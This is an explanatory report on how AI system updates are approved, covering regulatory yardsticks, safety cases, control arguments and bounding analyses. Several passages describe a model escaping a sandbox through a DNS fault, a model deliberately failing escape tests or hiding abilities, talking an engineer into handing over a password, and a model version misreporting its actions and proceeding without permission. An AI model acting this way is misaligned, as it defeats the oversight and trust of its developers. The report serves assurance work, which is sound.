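# Approving changes to AI systems whose behaviour cannot be bounded in advance

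## What it means to approve a change

Approving a change to an AI system means deciding that a modified version may replace one already in use. A regulator often has a say in that decision when the system is part of a medical device or a nuclear plant, but the developer's own reviewers decide for most other AI systems. In both cases, somebody accepted the earlier version because of tests and arguments about it, and now has to work out how much of that evidence still applies.

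Medical regulators met this difficulty early, and *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* discusses it as "the update problem". The rules for medicines and devices developed around products that stay the same after approval, as a pill does, but software that learns can keep changing. Authorising only the submitted version gives up much of the benefit of later learning, while authorising a system that may change exposes patients to risks that did not exist when the regulator reviewed it.

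### How a learned model changes

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the training examples well enough. A model that detects tumours in medical images classifies a shadow through the combined effect of many weights, rather than by a rule an engineer wrote about the shadow's shape.

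Some models can keep learning while in service, but regulated industries mostly avoid this. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, the British safety consultancy Adelard points out that the developer of such a model would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard judges this infeasible in most cases. A model in a regulated setting therefore usually stays fixed until people deliberately change it.

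Developers can change an AI system in several ways. They can retrain the model, which means running the training process again, typically on newer or larger data, to produce a new set of weights. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing training from the existing weights on a narrower set of examples, such as one hospital's scans or one company's refund policy. If the product runs on a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text), they can also replace the base model, the general-purpose model underneath the product.

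That swap may take one line of code. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which concerns language models that grade search results, describes how developers commonly change the model's identifier and trust the newer model to keep every ability of the older one. The paper counts a regression wherever the old model matched the human grade exactly and the new one did not. With one grading prompt, upgrading from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash produced a regression rate of 2.3%, but major overhauls brought severe losses.

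Other changes do not alter the weights. Most language-model products have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and editing it can alter the replies to every user. New tools or permissions let the same output do more. For example, a model that could only draft a bank transfer may now be able to send one. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. It lists access to additional tools and more computing power when answering, alongside further training, as possible reasons to revise the justification that a model's risks are acceptable.

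The people responsible for a product may not know that the model underneath it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) describes how companies that host language models revise them without announcing a new version. These updates can break functions, formatting or safety constraints in products that other firms have built on the models.

### Why nobody can list the behaviour beforehand

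Conventional safety software comes with a specification that states the right response to every input, and engineers can trace each requirement into the code. A learned model has no such specification. Adelard notes that anyone who could write down the right answer for every input could probably program the function without AI. The training data takes the place of the specification, and it may well differ from what the designers intended.

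Testers also cannot try every input. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10<sup>24,082</sup> possible forms. An engineer can test a steel beam at a few loads and infer the rest, because a beam that holds 10 tonnes also holds 7. A model's output is often too irregular for that, so a model that is right about two similar scans may still be wrong about a scan between them. Mathematical proof gives only limited help. Analysts can prove that the program which runs the model contains no run-time errors, but not, by doing so, that the model's answers are right.

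Changing a model adds a further difficulty. The same weights serve all inputs, so retraining a model to fix one error also alters how it handles cases it used to get right. Adelard considers this effect impossible to predict at present for all but the simplest models. Average accuracy can hide these changes. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two model families, Llama and Qwen, with 7 to 8 billion weights. Average accuracy rose with the new versions, although they did worse on some questions. Results changed reliably on 21% of the questions after a minor update and on 28% after a change of generation. The paper leaves open whether much larger models behave the same way.

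### Uncertain is not the same as unbounded

An uncertain quantity can still have a proven limit. Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a cooling pump, and a simple, separate circuit keeps that speed between 900 and 1,500 revolutions a minute whatever the controller requests. Nobody can predict the controller's next request, especially after retraining, but the speed will stay in that range as long as the circuit works. An engineer can then do a bounding analysis, which shows that no outcome within its assumptions can be worse than a stated value. The engineer assumes the worst permitted speed at the worst moment and checks that the plant survives.

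*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), relies on this distinction. The regulators know of no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and they doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance for most AI systems. But they think other components that limit the AI's possible outputs may eliminate the consequences of an unexpected failure.

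Some systems have no place for such a circuit. A language model that writes and runs code on the open internet can do harm by many routes, and blocking one of them does not limit the total harm. Other systems have a limit, but it is too high to be useful. At worst, a program that looks for tumours misses all of them, and knowing that does not help anyone decide whether to use it.

### Three yardsticks and one example

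An approver needs a basis for judging the predicted performance of a new version. One basis is a best estimate, the most realistic prediction of how the changed system will perform, made without deliberate pessimism. An approver who relies on it wants to know whether the change is likely to be an improvement and how wrong that judgement could be. Another basis is a conservative limit, a fixed value that the system must not cross even under pessimistic assumptions. A third is the prior approved value, the result the approver accepted for the version now in use. The approver compares the new version with this result.

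Nuclear engineers have argued over these choices for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), says that early analysts made their physical models and assumed plant conditions pessimistic to compensate for what they did not know. The agency now advises against doing this throughout an analysis unless scientific knowledge is limited, partly because pessimistic assumptions can hide important phenomena or cancel one another out. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for British nuclear practitioners, defines conservatism as "being on the safe side". It warns that overdoing it is fairly common and makes a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) larger and more expensive.

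An invented example shows how the yardsticks can give different results. A hospital uses an approved image classifier that finds 90% of tumours. The regulator has set a fixed floor of 80%, and also requires a new version to score no more than 2 percentage points below the approved one, which means at least 88%. (A real approval would also limit false alarms, since a program that flags every scan finds every tumour.) The developer retrains the classifier and tests it on 100 known tumours, of which it finds 91.

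The best estimate is therefore 91%, but another sample of 100 tumours might have given 87% or 94%. A confidence bound allows for this chance variation. The 95% lower confidence bound here is about 85%. If the true rate were 85%, a test on 100 tumours would still find 91 or more about one time in twenty, and at any lower true rate it would do so less often. A developer who always calculates the bound this way will put it above the true rate in no more than about 5% of tests.

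This is a statistical statement, much weaker than the guarantee from the pump's circuit. Such a calculation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same mix the system will meet in use, that the configuration stays fixed, and that the answers are marked correctly (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*).

| Yardstick | What the new version needs | What the test gives | Verdict |
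|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | A realistic prediction above 90% | 91% | Better than the old version |
| Conservative limit | A lower bound of at least 80% | About 85% | Clears the floor |
| Prior approved value | A lower bound of at least 88% | About 85% | Not shown to be close enough |

The best estimate is that the new version is one point better, so a developer who had to guess which version is better should pick the new one. But the evidence is weak, because a classifier with a true rate of exactly 90% would score 91 or more in about 45% of such tests.

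Chance is a poor explanation, however, for the new version clearing the 80% floor. If its true rate were only 80%, it would score 91 or more in about one in 400 tests. The margin, the distance between the predicted result and the limit, is about five points when measured from the lower bound. That is enough to allow for bad luck in the sample, but it might not allow for a difference between the sample and the patients. If tumours at another hospital are smaller and detection there is six points lower, the lower bound drops to 79% and the new version no longer clears the floor.

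The classifier fails against the prior approved value, even though 91 is more than 90, because the developer has to show that the loss is no greater than 2 points and this test cannot rule out a greater one. A classifier with a true rate of 88%, the limit of what the regulator allows, would score 91 or better more than one time in five. The evidence is therefore too thin, and more of it could reverse the verdict. If the classifier kept finding 91% of tumours, a test on roughly 300 to 350 would raise the lower bound above 88%, while if it found exactly 90%, the developer would need about 700.

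Statisticians call the permitted 2 points a non-inferiority margin. The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, illustrates both this kind of test and the fixed floor with hypothetical products in its December 2024 guidance on planned changes. The maker of software that monitors intensive-care patients may retrain it to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. Another product highlights possible cancers during imaging, and its maker may speed it up if accuracy does not fall below a preset level.

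The outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance differs from the last registered result by a statistically significant amount. The difference between a score of 91 out of 100 and a registered 90% is far from significant. Retraining the tumour classifier would therefore be a minor change, which its manufacturer could manage without a new submission, even though the retrained classifier fails the non-inferiority test. A small test makes a change more likely to count as minor under the Chinese rule, but less likely to pass the non-inferiority test.

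For simplicity, the example treats the old version's 90% as exactly known. Suppose the developer runs both versions on the same 100 tumours, and the old one finds 90 and the new one 91. The two versions might disagree about only one tumour, or about as many as 19, with ten newly found and nine newly missed. In the second case, nine patients would be worse off even though the new version finds more tumours overall.

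### Where approvers disagree

Six views have emerged on when a change should go ahead:

- The developer must first keep the consequences within conservative limits, so that even the worst assumed behaviour of the new version does no intolerable harm.
- A best estimate is enough, provided that the developer states its uncertainty and the approver takes that uncertainty into account.
- The new version need only be no worse than the approved one, an idea close to the American nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 on changes that a plant may make without asking first.
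- The regulator should approve the procedure for changes in advance, as in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which a manufacturer describes planned modifications and the methods for checking them, and then needs no new submission for each one.
- A changed model is a new system and needs a full assessment of its own. The EU code leans this way for significant updates, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads it.
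- The developer should release a change in stages, to a few users at first, and reverse it if it fails.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how long some patients should wait for a better classifier so that others are spared a worse one. But much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether engineers can confine the effects of changing a learned model. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned language models for narrow purposes and found that only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed fell inside the area the developer had declared. People also disagree about what testing and past operation can show about rare failures. A trial on 100 tumours can measure a 10% miss rate fairly well, but it reveals almost nothing about an error that affects one patient in 100,000. Finally, they disagree about who can reliably decide that a change is small,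 since in many approval systems the developer decides and the regulator is told only about changes the developer has classed as large.

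## How a change reopens the safety case

Approvers who disagree about which standards to apply can still keep track of their evidence in the same kind of document, a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers now also write them for aircraft, cars and tall buildings.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as a test result or an audit, and an argument is the rule that leads from those facts to the claim. Most cases also contain assumptions, which are claims the writers accept without proof. Since each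 claim concerns a particular object, replacing the object puts the claim in doubt, even if the document stays the same.

### A small safety case

A hypothetical software company uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to fix bugs in its product. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the company's network. A smaller model, the monitor, inspects every change the agent proposes, and an engineer then reads the change before release.

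The company wants to show that the agent, while it runs on model A, is very unlikely to get harmful code into the product. The agent could do so by breaking out of the sandbox and altering the product directly, or by proposing a harmful change that passes both checks. The case therefore has two branches with two claims each.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking out | The sandbox has no open route to the release server | An audit of the network settings | Nobody alters the settings later |
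| Breaking out | Model A cannot force its way out | 200 escape attempts by model A, all failures | Model A tried as hard as it could |
| Passing the checks | The monitor flags 98% of harmful changes | It flagged 294 of 300 that model A wrote on request | Real harmful changes are no subtler |
| Passing the checks | The engineer catches 90% of harmful changes | Engineers found 45 of 50 in a trial | The agent proposes 40 changes a day, which leaves 12 minutes for each |

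If the two checks fail independently, a harmful change passes both in 2% × 10% = 0.2% of attempts, or one in 500.

### Replacing the model

Now the company replaces model A with a more capable model B. The top claim names model A, so nothing in the document covers the new agent yet. Somebody has to trace which parts of the system, and which evidence about it, the change affects. This is called change impact analysis, and engineers traditionally do it by hand. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes a method that highlights some of the affected parts automatically.

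The escape attempts are the simplest item. Model A's two hundred failures to escape are evidence only about model A, so the company must run the test again after the change.

The monitor has not changed, but its test is also out of date because model A wrote the harmful changes used in it. Suppose the company has model B write 300 new harmful changes and the monitor flags only 270 of them, or 90%.

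The engineers' result still holds when they have 12 minutes per change. But model B works faster and proposes 160 changes a day, which leaves them 3 minutes for each, so the safety case can no longer rely on that result. In a new trial at that pace, the engineers find 25 of 50 harmful changes. A harmful change now passes both checks in 10% × 50% = 5% of attempts, 25 times as often as before, although the company has altered neither check. Even 5% may be too optimistic, since code subtle enough to fool the monitor is probably also harder for a hurried engineer to catch. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns against assuming that failures are independent, even when separate development has made the components different.

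Swapping the model weakens the network audit as evidence, even though the settings stay the same. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and examining safety cases, separates the measured claim, that the settings match the design, from the useful claim the company needs, that the agent cannot reach the release server. To get from the first to the second, the company has to assume that the design has no gap the agent could find, which was a safer assumption about model A than it is about model B. OpenAI had a gap of this kind on 20 September 2026, when one of its research models used a faulty DNS setting (DNS turns internet names into addresses) to get past the network isolation and reach part of the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

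The company also needs to check the structure of the tree. It can split its top claim into two branches only if they cover every route to harm, a condition that Assurance 2.0 treats as a separate "side-claim". Model B may write persuasively enough to talk an engineer into handing over a password, which model A could not have done. Repeating the old tests would not reveal this new route, so the company has to notice it and add a branch for it.

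All this assumes that the company knows its model has changed, but a customer of an outside supplier may not know. Such customers could trace the effects of an update more easily if suppliers gave them a safety case for the model itself. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers do not currently do this.

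### Recorded doubts

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a claim that expresses a doubt about some part of the case. A reviewer of the example might enter the defeater "model A failed the escape test on purpose". The writers then have to refute it with an argument and evidence, or accept it as a residual risk, meaning a danger they acknowledge and tolerate. They can keep refuted defeaters in the file so that later evaluators see which doubts someone has already considered.

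A change can invalidate a refutation as well as a claim. Suppose the company dismissed the doubt about deliberate failure because its staff read model A's written reasoning and found honest attempts. If model B writes down less of its reasoning, the doubt is open again. Reviewers of model B can check whether the answer to each old defeater still holds, then look for doubts that only model B raises.

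Some doubts about a safety case concern timing. Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write code for its robots. One part of the case covers taking the agent down if it misbehaves. The recorded challenges to that part include the delay between detecting misbehaviour and responding to it, growth in the agent's capability during the period the claim covers, and code already inside shipped products. That code would remain a problem even if the company went back to the old model immediately.

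Assurance 2.0 also has reviewers ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their belief in a claim. One measure is the logarithm of this ratio:

P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose model A would certainly fail all 200 attempts if it could not escape, and would have a 5% chance of failing them all if it could. Failing all 200 is then 20 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.05) if model A cannot escape as if it can. After seeing that result, a reviewer who started at even odds would be about 95% confident that model A cannot escape.

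Model B is better at recognising tests, and the reviewer thinks that if it could escape, it would hide this ability half the time. A clean result is then only twice as likely from a model that can't escape as from one that can, which leaves the reviewer about 67% confident that Model B can't. So the company can repeat the test and get the same result, but still have a weaker safety case than before.

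Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished safety case to be indefeasible, meaning that its reviewers cannot conceive of new information that would change their judgement. Writers can at least aim for this when the case covers one fixed version. It is hard to see how they could if the case is meant to cover future versions, because test results from those versions are the sort of information that could change the reviewers' judgement.

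### What an update does to each argument

Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, needed arguments that did not depend on understanding how a model works inside. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds in 2024:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: safeguards would stop the model if it tried.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but will not.
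- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), also included arguments that rest directly on an estimate of the risk.

The inability argument is attractive while models are weak, because the developer does not have to show that the model is aligned or that the safeguards work. In a typical version, the developer picks tasks that require the skills needed for a serious cyberattack. If the model fails those tasks even with good tools and expert prompting, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the attack.

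An upgrade threatens a safety case based on the model's inability to cause harm, because most upgrades are meant to make the model more capable. If the new version passes the test tasks, it may still be harmless, since a real attack is probably harder than the test. But the developer can no longer cite failure on those tasks as evidence. It can write harder tasks and see whether the model fails them, or it can stop claiming inability and rely on safeguards.

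The premise that a model is unable to cause harm can also become false without any change to its weights. A developer who adds a code-execution tool to an approved model needs to test the premise again.

When a change reopens a safety case, reviewers need to know why the original evidence was thought to support its claims. One published template is meant for showing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Feakins and colleagues criticise it for placing evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no stated argument connecting the two. A later reviewer can see that the old model failed some tasks but not why those tasks were enough, and so cannot tell whether they are enough for the new model.

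OpenAI has rules for when a safety case can no longer rest on a model's lack of capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of doing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented ways of doing severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its then-unreleased Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest isolation rules to the model. Many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to secured environments. The monitoring alone added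 an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI had other reasons to tighten security, including a July hack of the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models. But the episode gives some idea of what a developer has to build once it can no longer argue that its model is incapable of severe harm.

A control argument holds up better because it is already based on the assumption that the model may try to do harm. But its evidence comes from tests in which a model or a person attacked the safeguards, and a stronger model can attack them more effectively. The developer has to repeat the attack with the new version, as the software company did with its monitor.

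A new version of a model can be less trustworthy than the last, even when the same developer trains both in much the same way. OpenAI prepared GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want from it. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI scrapped the release, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). A safety case that had carried over the evidence about GPT-6 Astra's conduct would have been wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra.

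When a safety case relies on deference to an adviser, every judgement the adviser gave needs to be reviewed if the developer changes the adviser. Changing only the system under review may leave the adviser unable to understand it. An argument from estimated risk usually combines several estimates, such as the chance that the model can cause the harm and the chance that the safeguards fail, and an update may change each of them.

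### Linking claims to live measurements

Working through a tree by hand is slow, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that AI agents may change too fast for people to keep up. Traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable product, a stable body of evidence and a change process that people manage. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents, which may rewrite their own workflows and produce or summarise the evidence.

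A traditional safety case may become wrong or obsolete while the system is running, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024). Safety engineers partly address this with a dynamic safety case, which includes monitors that keep checking the system's requirements after deployment. Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

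Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Lee and colleagues describe the proposal as a management system for revising a safety case over time, partly by software, with a case about cyber abilities as the main example. It links claims to the state of the AI system through "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that bear on whether a claim still holds.

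For the software company, a natural indicator for the engineers' claim would be the time available per change. The original trial allowed 12 minutes, and the company might set a minimum of 10. When model B's output cuts the time available to 3 minutes, the software automatically marks that claim and the claims above it in the tree for review.

However, the persuasion route has no indicator, because nobody thought of it when drawing the tree. Runtime data also comes too late for the decision to deploy, since the new model produces none until it is in operation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, already requires safety performance indicators. But *Towards an Argument Pattern* finds that the founding research on dynamic safety cases left open how to define the monitors, connect a violation to the case and respond to the violation.

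Changing the model can also make failure statistics misleading. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that some dynamic safety cases use counts from operation to update the probabilities in the argument. Suppose the old version failed 10 times in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 0.1%, and the new version has failed 5 times in its first 500, a rate of 1%. Pooling the counts gives 15 failures in 10,500 tasks, or about 0.14%, which hides most of the tenfold increase. The developer has to restart the count when the model changes, or at least give the old record much less weight.

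### Evidence from the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, criticise the 2024 proposals. They object that safety cases for frontier models rely mostly on tests of a finished model. Aircraft, they write, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to start the safety case when the project begins, record the hazards and what was done about each one, and maintain the case until the system goes out of use.

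If a safety case contains only test results, little of it still applies once the model changes. A fuller case would also record, for example, how the developer screened the training data for material on weapons. That record may still apply after a light fine-tune on other data. It will not apply after retraining on new data unless the developer screens that data too, but reviewers will at least know what to ask for.

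The York group had proposed its own approach in 2025, the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded). It covers the whole system in its setting rather than the model alone, and considers safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness. For a model update, this would mean checking the effects on the system's users as well as repeating the tests for harmful capabilities.

Aircraft makers, however, know far more about why a wing holds than AI developers know about why a model refuses a request. Good records of training decisions cannot replace that knowledge. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to frontier models.

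### How developers use safety cases now

OpenAI has moved some way towards covering development as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz lists the guidelines' main headings, which include recorded dissents, approval by senior leaders, an account of the remaining risks and the ability to roll back. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

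OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers deployment. A model moves from research to use by employees to release to outsiders, and it needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A model can need a new safety argument when it moves to a new stage, even if its weights have not changed. During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment and relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, which amounts to a control argument. After release, the model has more access to the world and more depends on its alignment, so OpenAI needs more evidence that the model is trustworthy. To keep the control evidence current, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the research environment.

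The company also enforces part of this in software. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from a model, a central service checks that the job still has permission to run. This makes it hard to start such work without a safety case, but reviewers still have to judge whether the case is right about the latest version of the model.

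### Arguing towards a decision already taken

A developer that has spent a great deal on a new model wants to release it, and its own staff write the safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that under this pressure safety cases will probably fail to stop dangerous models. In Westover's view, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will fall back on unprincipled judgement and companies will carry on "with a stamp of approval". Feakins and colleagues discuss a related complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that having to argue for safety harms a developer's thinking and that its staff should concentrate on collecting evidence.

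Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards of their field, and Feakins and colleagues call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". Updates probably make these problems worse, because a case already exists, the new version of the system looks much like the old one, and changing the version number takes less work than reopening every claim. Barrett and colleagues add that AI can now generate coherent safety documents that no human really understands.

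One remedy is to build opposition into the safety case. Sceptics can record their doubts as defeaters, and Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that, for a proper safety case, developers gather evidence throughout development, so most of it should exist before anyone is under pressure to meet a release date. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the case, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed these tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

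These remedies depend on someone being willing to refuse approval. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will test claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion" and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

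OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an internal review can stop a new version. But it is weak evidence against Westover's objection, because the company gave up little. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and Altman said the new model would not have been good for users. The objection concerns a harder case, in which the new version is much more useful than the old one and the doubts about its safety are difficult to settle.

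## The view that consequences must first be kept within conservative limits

Reviewers under pressure to release a useful model may not weigh the doubts about it fairly. One remedy is to make approval depend as little as possible on what anyone believes about the model. On this view, the developer first arranges the surrounding system so that even the worst behaviour of a new version would do only tolerable harm, and considers how well the version performs separately.

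The argument rests on three conditions:

- The model can affect the world only through certain outputs, such as the setting of a valve.
- Equipment that does not depend on the model keeps those outputs within a known range.
- Any sequence of outputs within that range, even at the worst moment, leads to a tolerable result.

If these conditions hold, the harm stays tolerable whatever the model does. None of them concerns the model's accuracy, training or motives, so they can still hold after the model is replaced. The approver does not have to estimate how often the new version will fail or work out how retraining has changed it. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that, with such limits in place, people may be able to trust the wider architecture instead of the AI component.

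### Conservative analysis in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have used this kind of reasoning for decades, most famously for loss-of-coolant accidents. In such an accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. If the cladding gets too hot, it reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. Brittle tubes may shatter when emergency cooling water reaches them, and the fuel may then be impossible to cool.

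The American rule, 10 CFR 50.46, limits the calculated results of the accident. According to eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the cladding must not get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation must not use up more than 17% of its thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

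A plant's owner can calculate these results under the fixed, pessimistic rules of Appendix K. Since the NRC amended the regulation in 1988, the owner can instead use a realistic model and account for its uncertainty. Most plants still relied on Appendix K in 2000, according to the NRC. The NRC counts about 40 required and acceptable features of a calculation in the appendix. The table lists some of them, from eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

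| Matter | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | 1.02 times the licensed power, to allow for instrument error |
| Heat from decaying fission products | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard |
| Reaction between cladding and steam | The steam never runs short |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has already happened |
| Cooling once the fuel surface has dried out | Efficient boiling does not resume while the water is escaping, even if the calculation suggests it would |

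The first two assumptions multiply, so the analyst works with about 1.22 times the decay heat that the standard gives for the licensed power. The analyst also has to try a range of breaks, up to a complete severing of the largest pipe, and design for the worst. Nobody expects a real accident to go this way, but if the cladding stays below 2,200°F in such a calculation, the owner does not need to predict exactly how one would unfold.

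The rule also covers changes to the calculation. If a revised method or a corrected error changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F, the owner must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller changes are added together regardless of direction, so one can't cancel another. For example, a correction that raises the temperature by 30°F and another that lowers it by 25°F count as 55°F, although the net change is only 5°F.

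This method does not transfer directly to the inside of a learned model. An engineer knows that more decay heat makes cladding hotter, and so knows which way to err. Nobody can tell which of a model's millions of weights to raise to get a pessimistic version. A conservative analysis of an AI system therefore assumes that the model sends the worst output it can, and applies the calculation to the equipment around it.

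### Limits, monitors and a controller that takes over

The simplest protection is to restrict the model's outputs. Adelard describes several ways to do this, such as an output format that allows only certain values, conventional software that caps the output, or a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. The system does not check whether the output is correct and operates normally whatever it receives. The developer therefore has to show that every possible combination of outputs is safe, since settings that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Adelard thinks this is feasible only for simple outputs or for systems with physical constraints.

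A fixed range is sometimes not enough, because a setting that is safe now may be dangerous in ten minutes. Engineers can then add a monitor, a separate component that checks for signs of trouble. In a simplex architecture, also called run-time assurance, the learned controller runs the system most of the time. If the monitor detects that the system is nearing an unsafe state, it hands control to a simple, already verified controller. This controller can be slow and wasteful as long as it reliably brings the system to a safe state. The three nuclear regulators likewise favour keeping the technology that guards against AI failures as simple as possible.

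### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a learned controller sets the flow into a 10,000-litre tank of contaminated water. The inlet valve passes at most 50 litres a second, however far the controller opens it. A separate monitor reads the water level. When the reading reaches 9,000 litres, the monitor disconnects the controller and closes the valve.

The engineer makes pessimistic assumptions about everything else. The sensor may read 100 litres too low, and the monitor may take 2 seconds to react. The valve takes 10 seconds to close and lets the full flow through until the last moment. Meanwhile, nothing leaves the tank. The highest possible level is then:

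9,000 + 100 + 50 × (2 + 10) = 9,700 litres

That leaves a margin of 300 litres. The sum does not depend on the learned controller, so the developer can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. Even a new version that commanded full flow all day could not make the tank overflow.

However, the proof depends on the numbers in it, and a new model often comes with other changes. If the developer also fits a valve that passes 80 litres a second, the highest level becomes 10,060 litres and the tank can overflow. It can also overflow if the new model is larger and shares a computer with the monitor. If the extra load slows the monitor's reaction from 2 seconds to 10, the level could reach 10,100 litres. The developer must also check for new routes to harm, such as permission to recalibrate the level sensor or open a second inlet.

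How often the new version sets off the monitor also needs rechecking. The proof assumes that the valve closes, but suppose it sticks once in 10,000 attempts. If the old version triggered the monitor once a year, the valve would fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If the new version triggers it twice a day, the valve would fail about once in 14 years. In an example from the nuclear regulators, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts undue demand on its safety systems.

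Finally, the developer still has to show that the new version is useful because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator would also stay within the bounds.

### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers can sometimes directly prove a limit on the outputs of a neural network, the usual kind of learned model, which is made of layers of simple calculations. This is called neural network verification, and it covers every input in a stated region rather than only the inputs that somebody tested.

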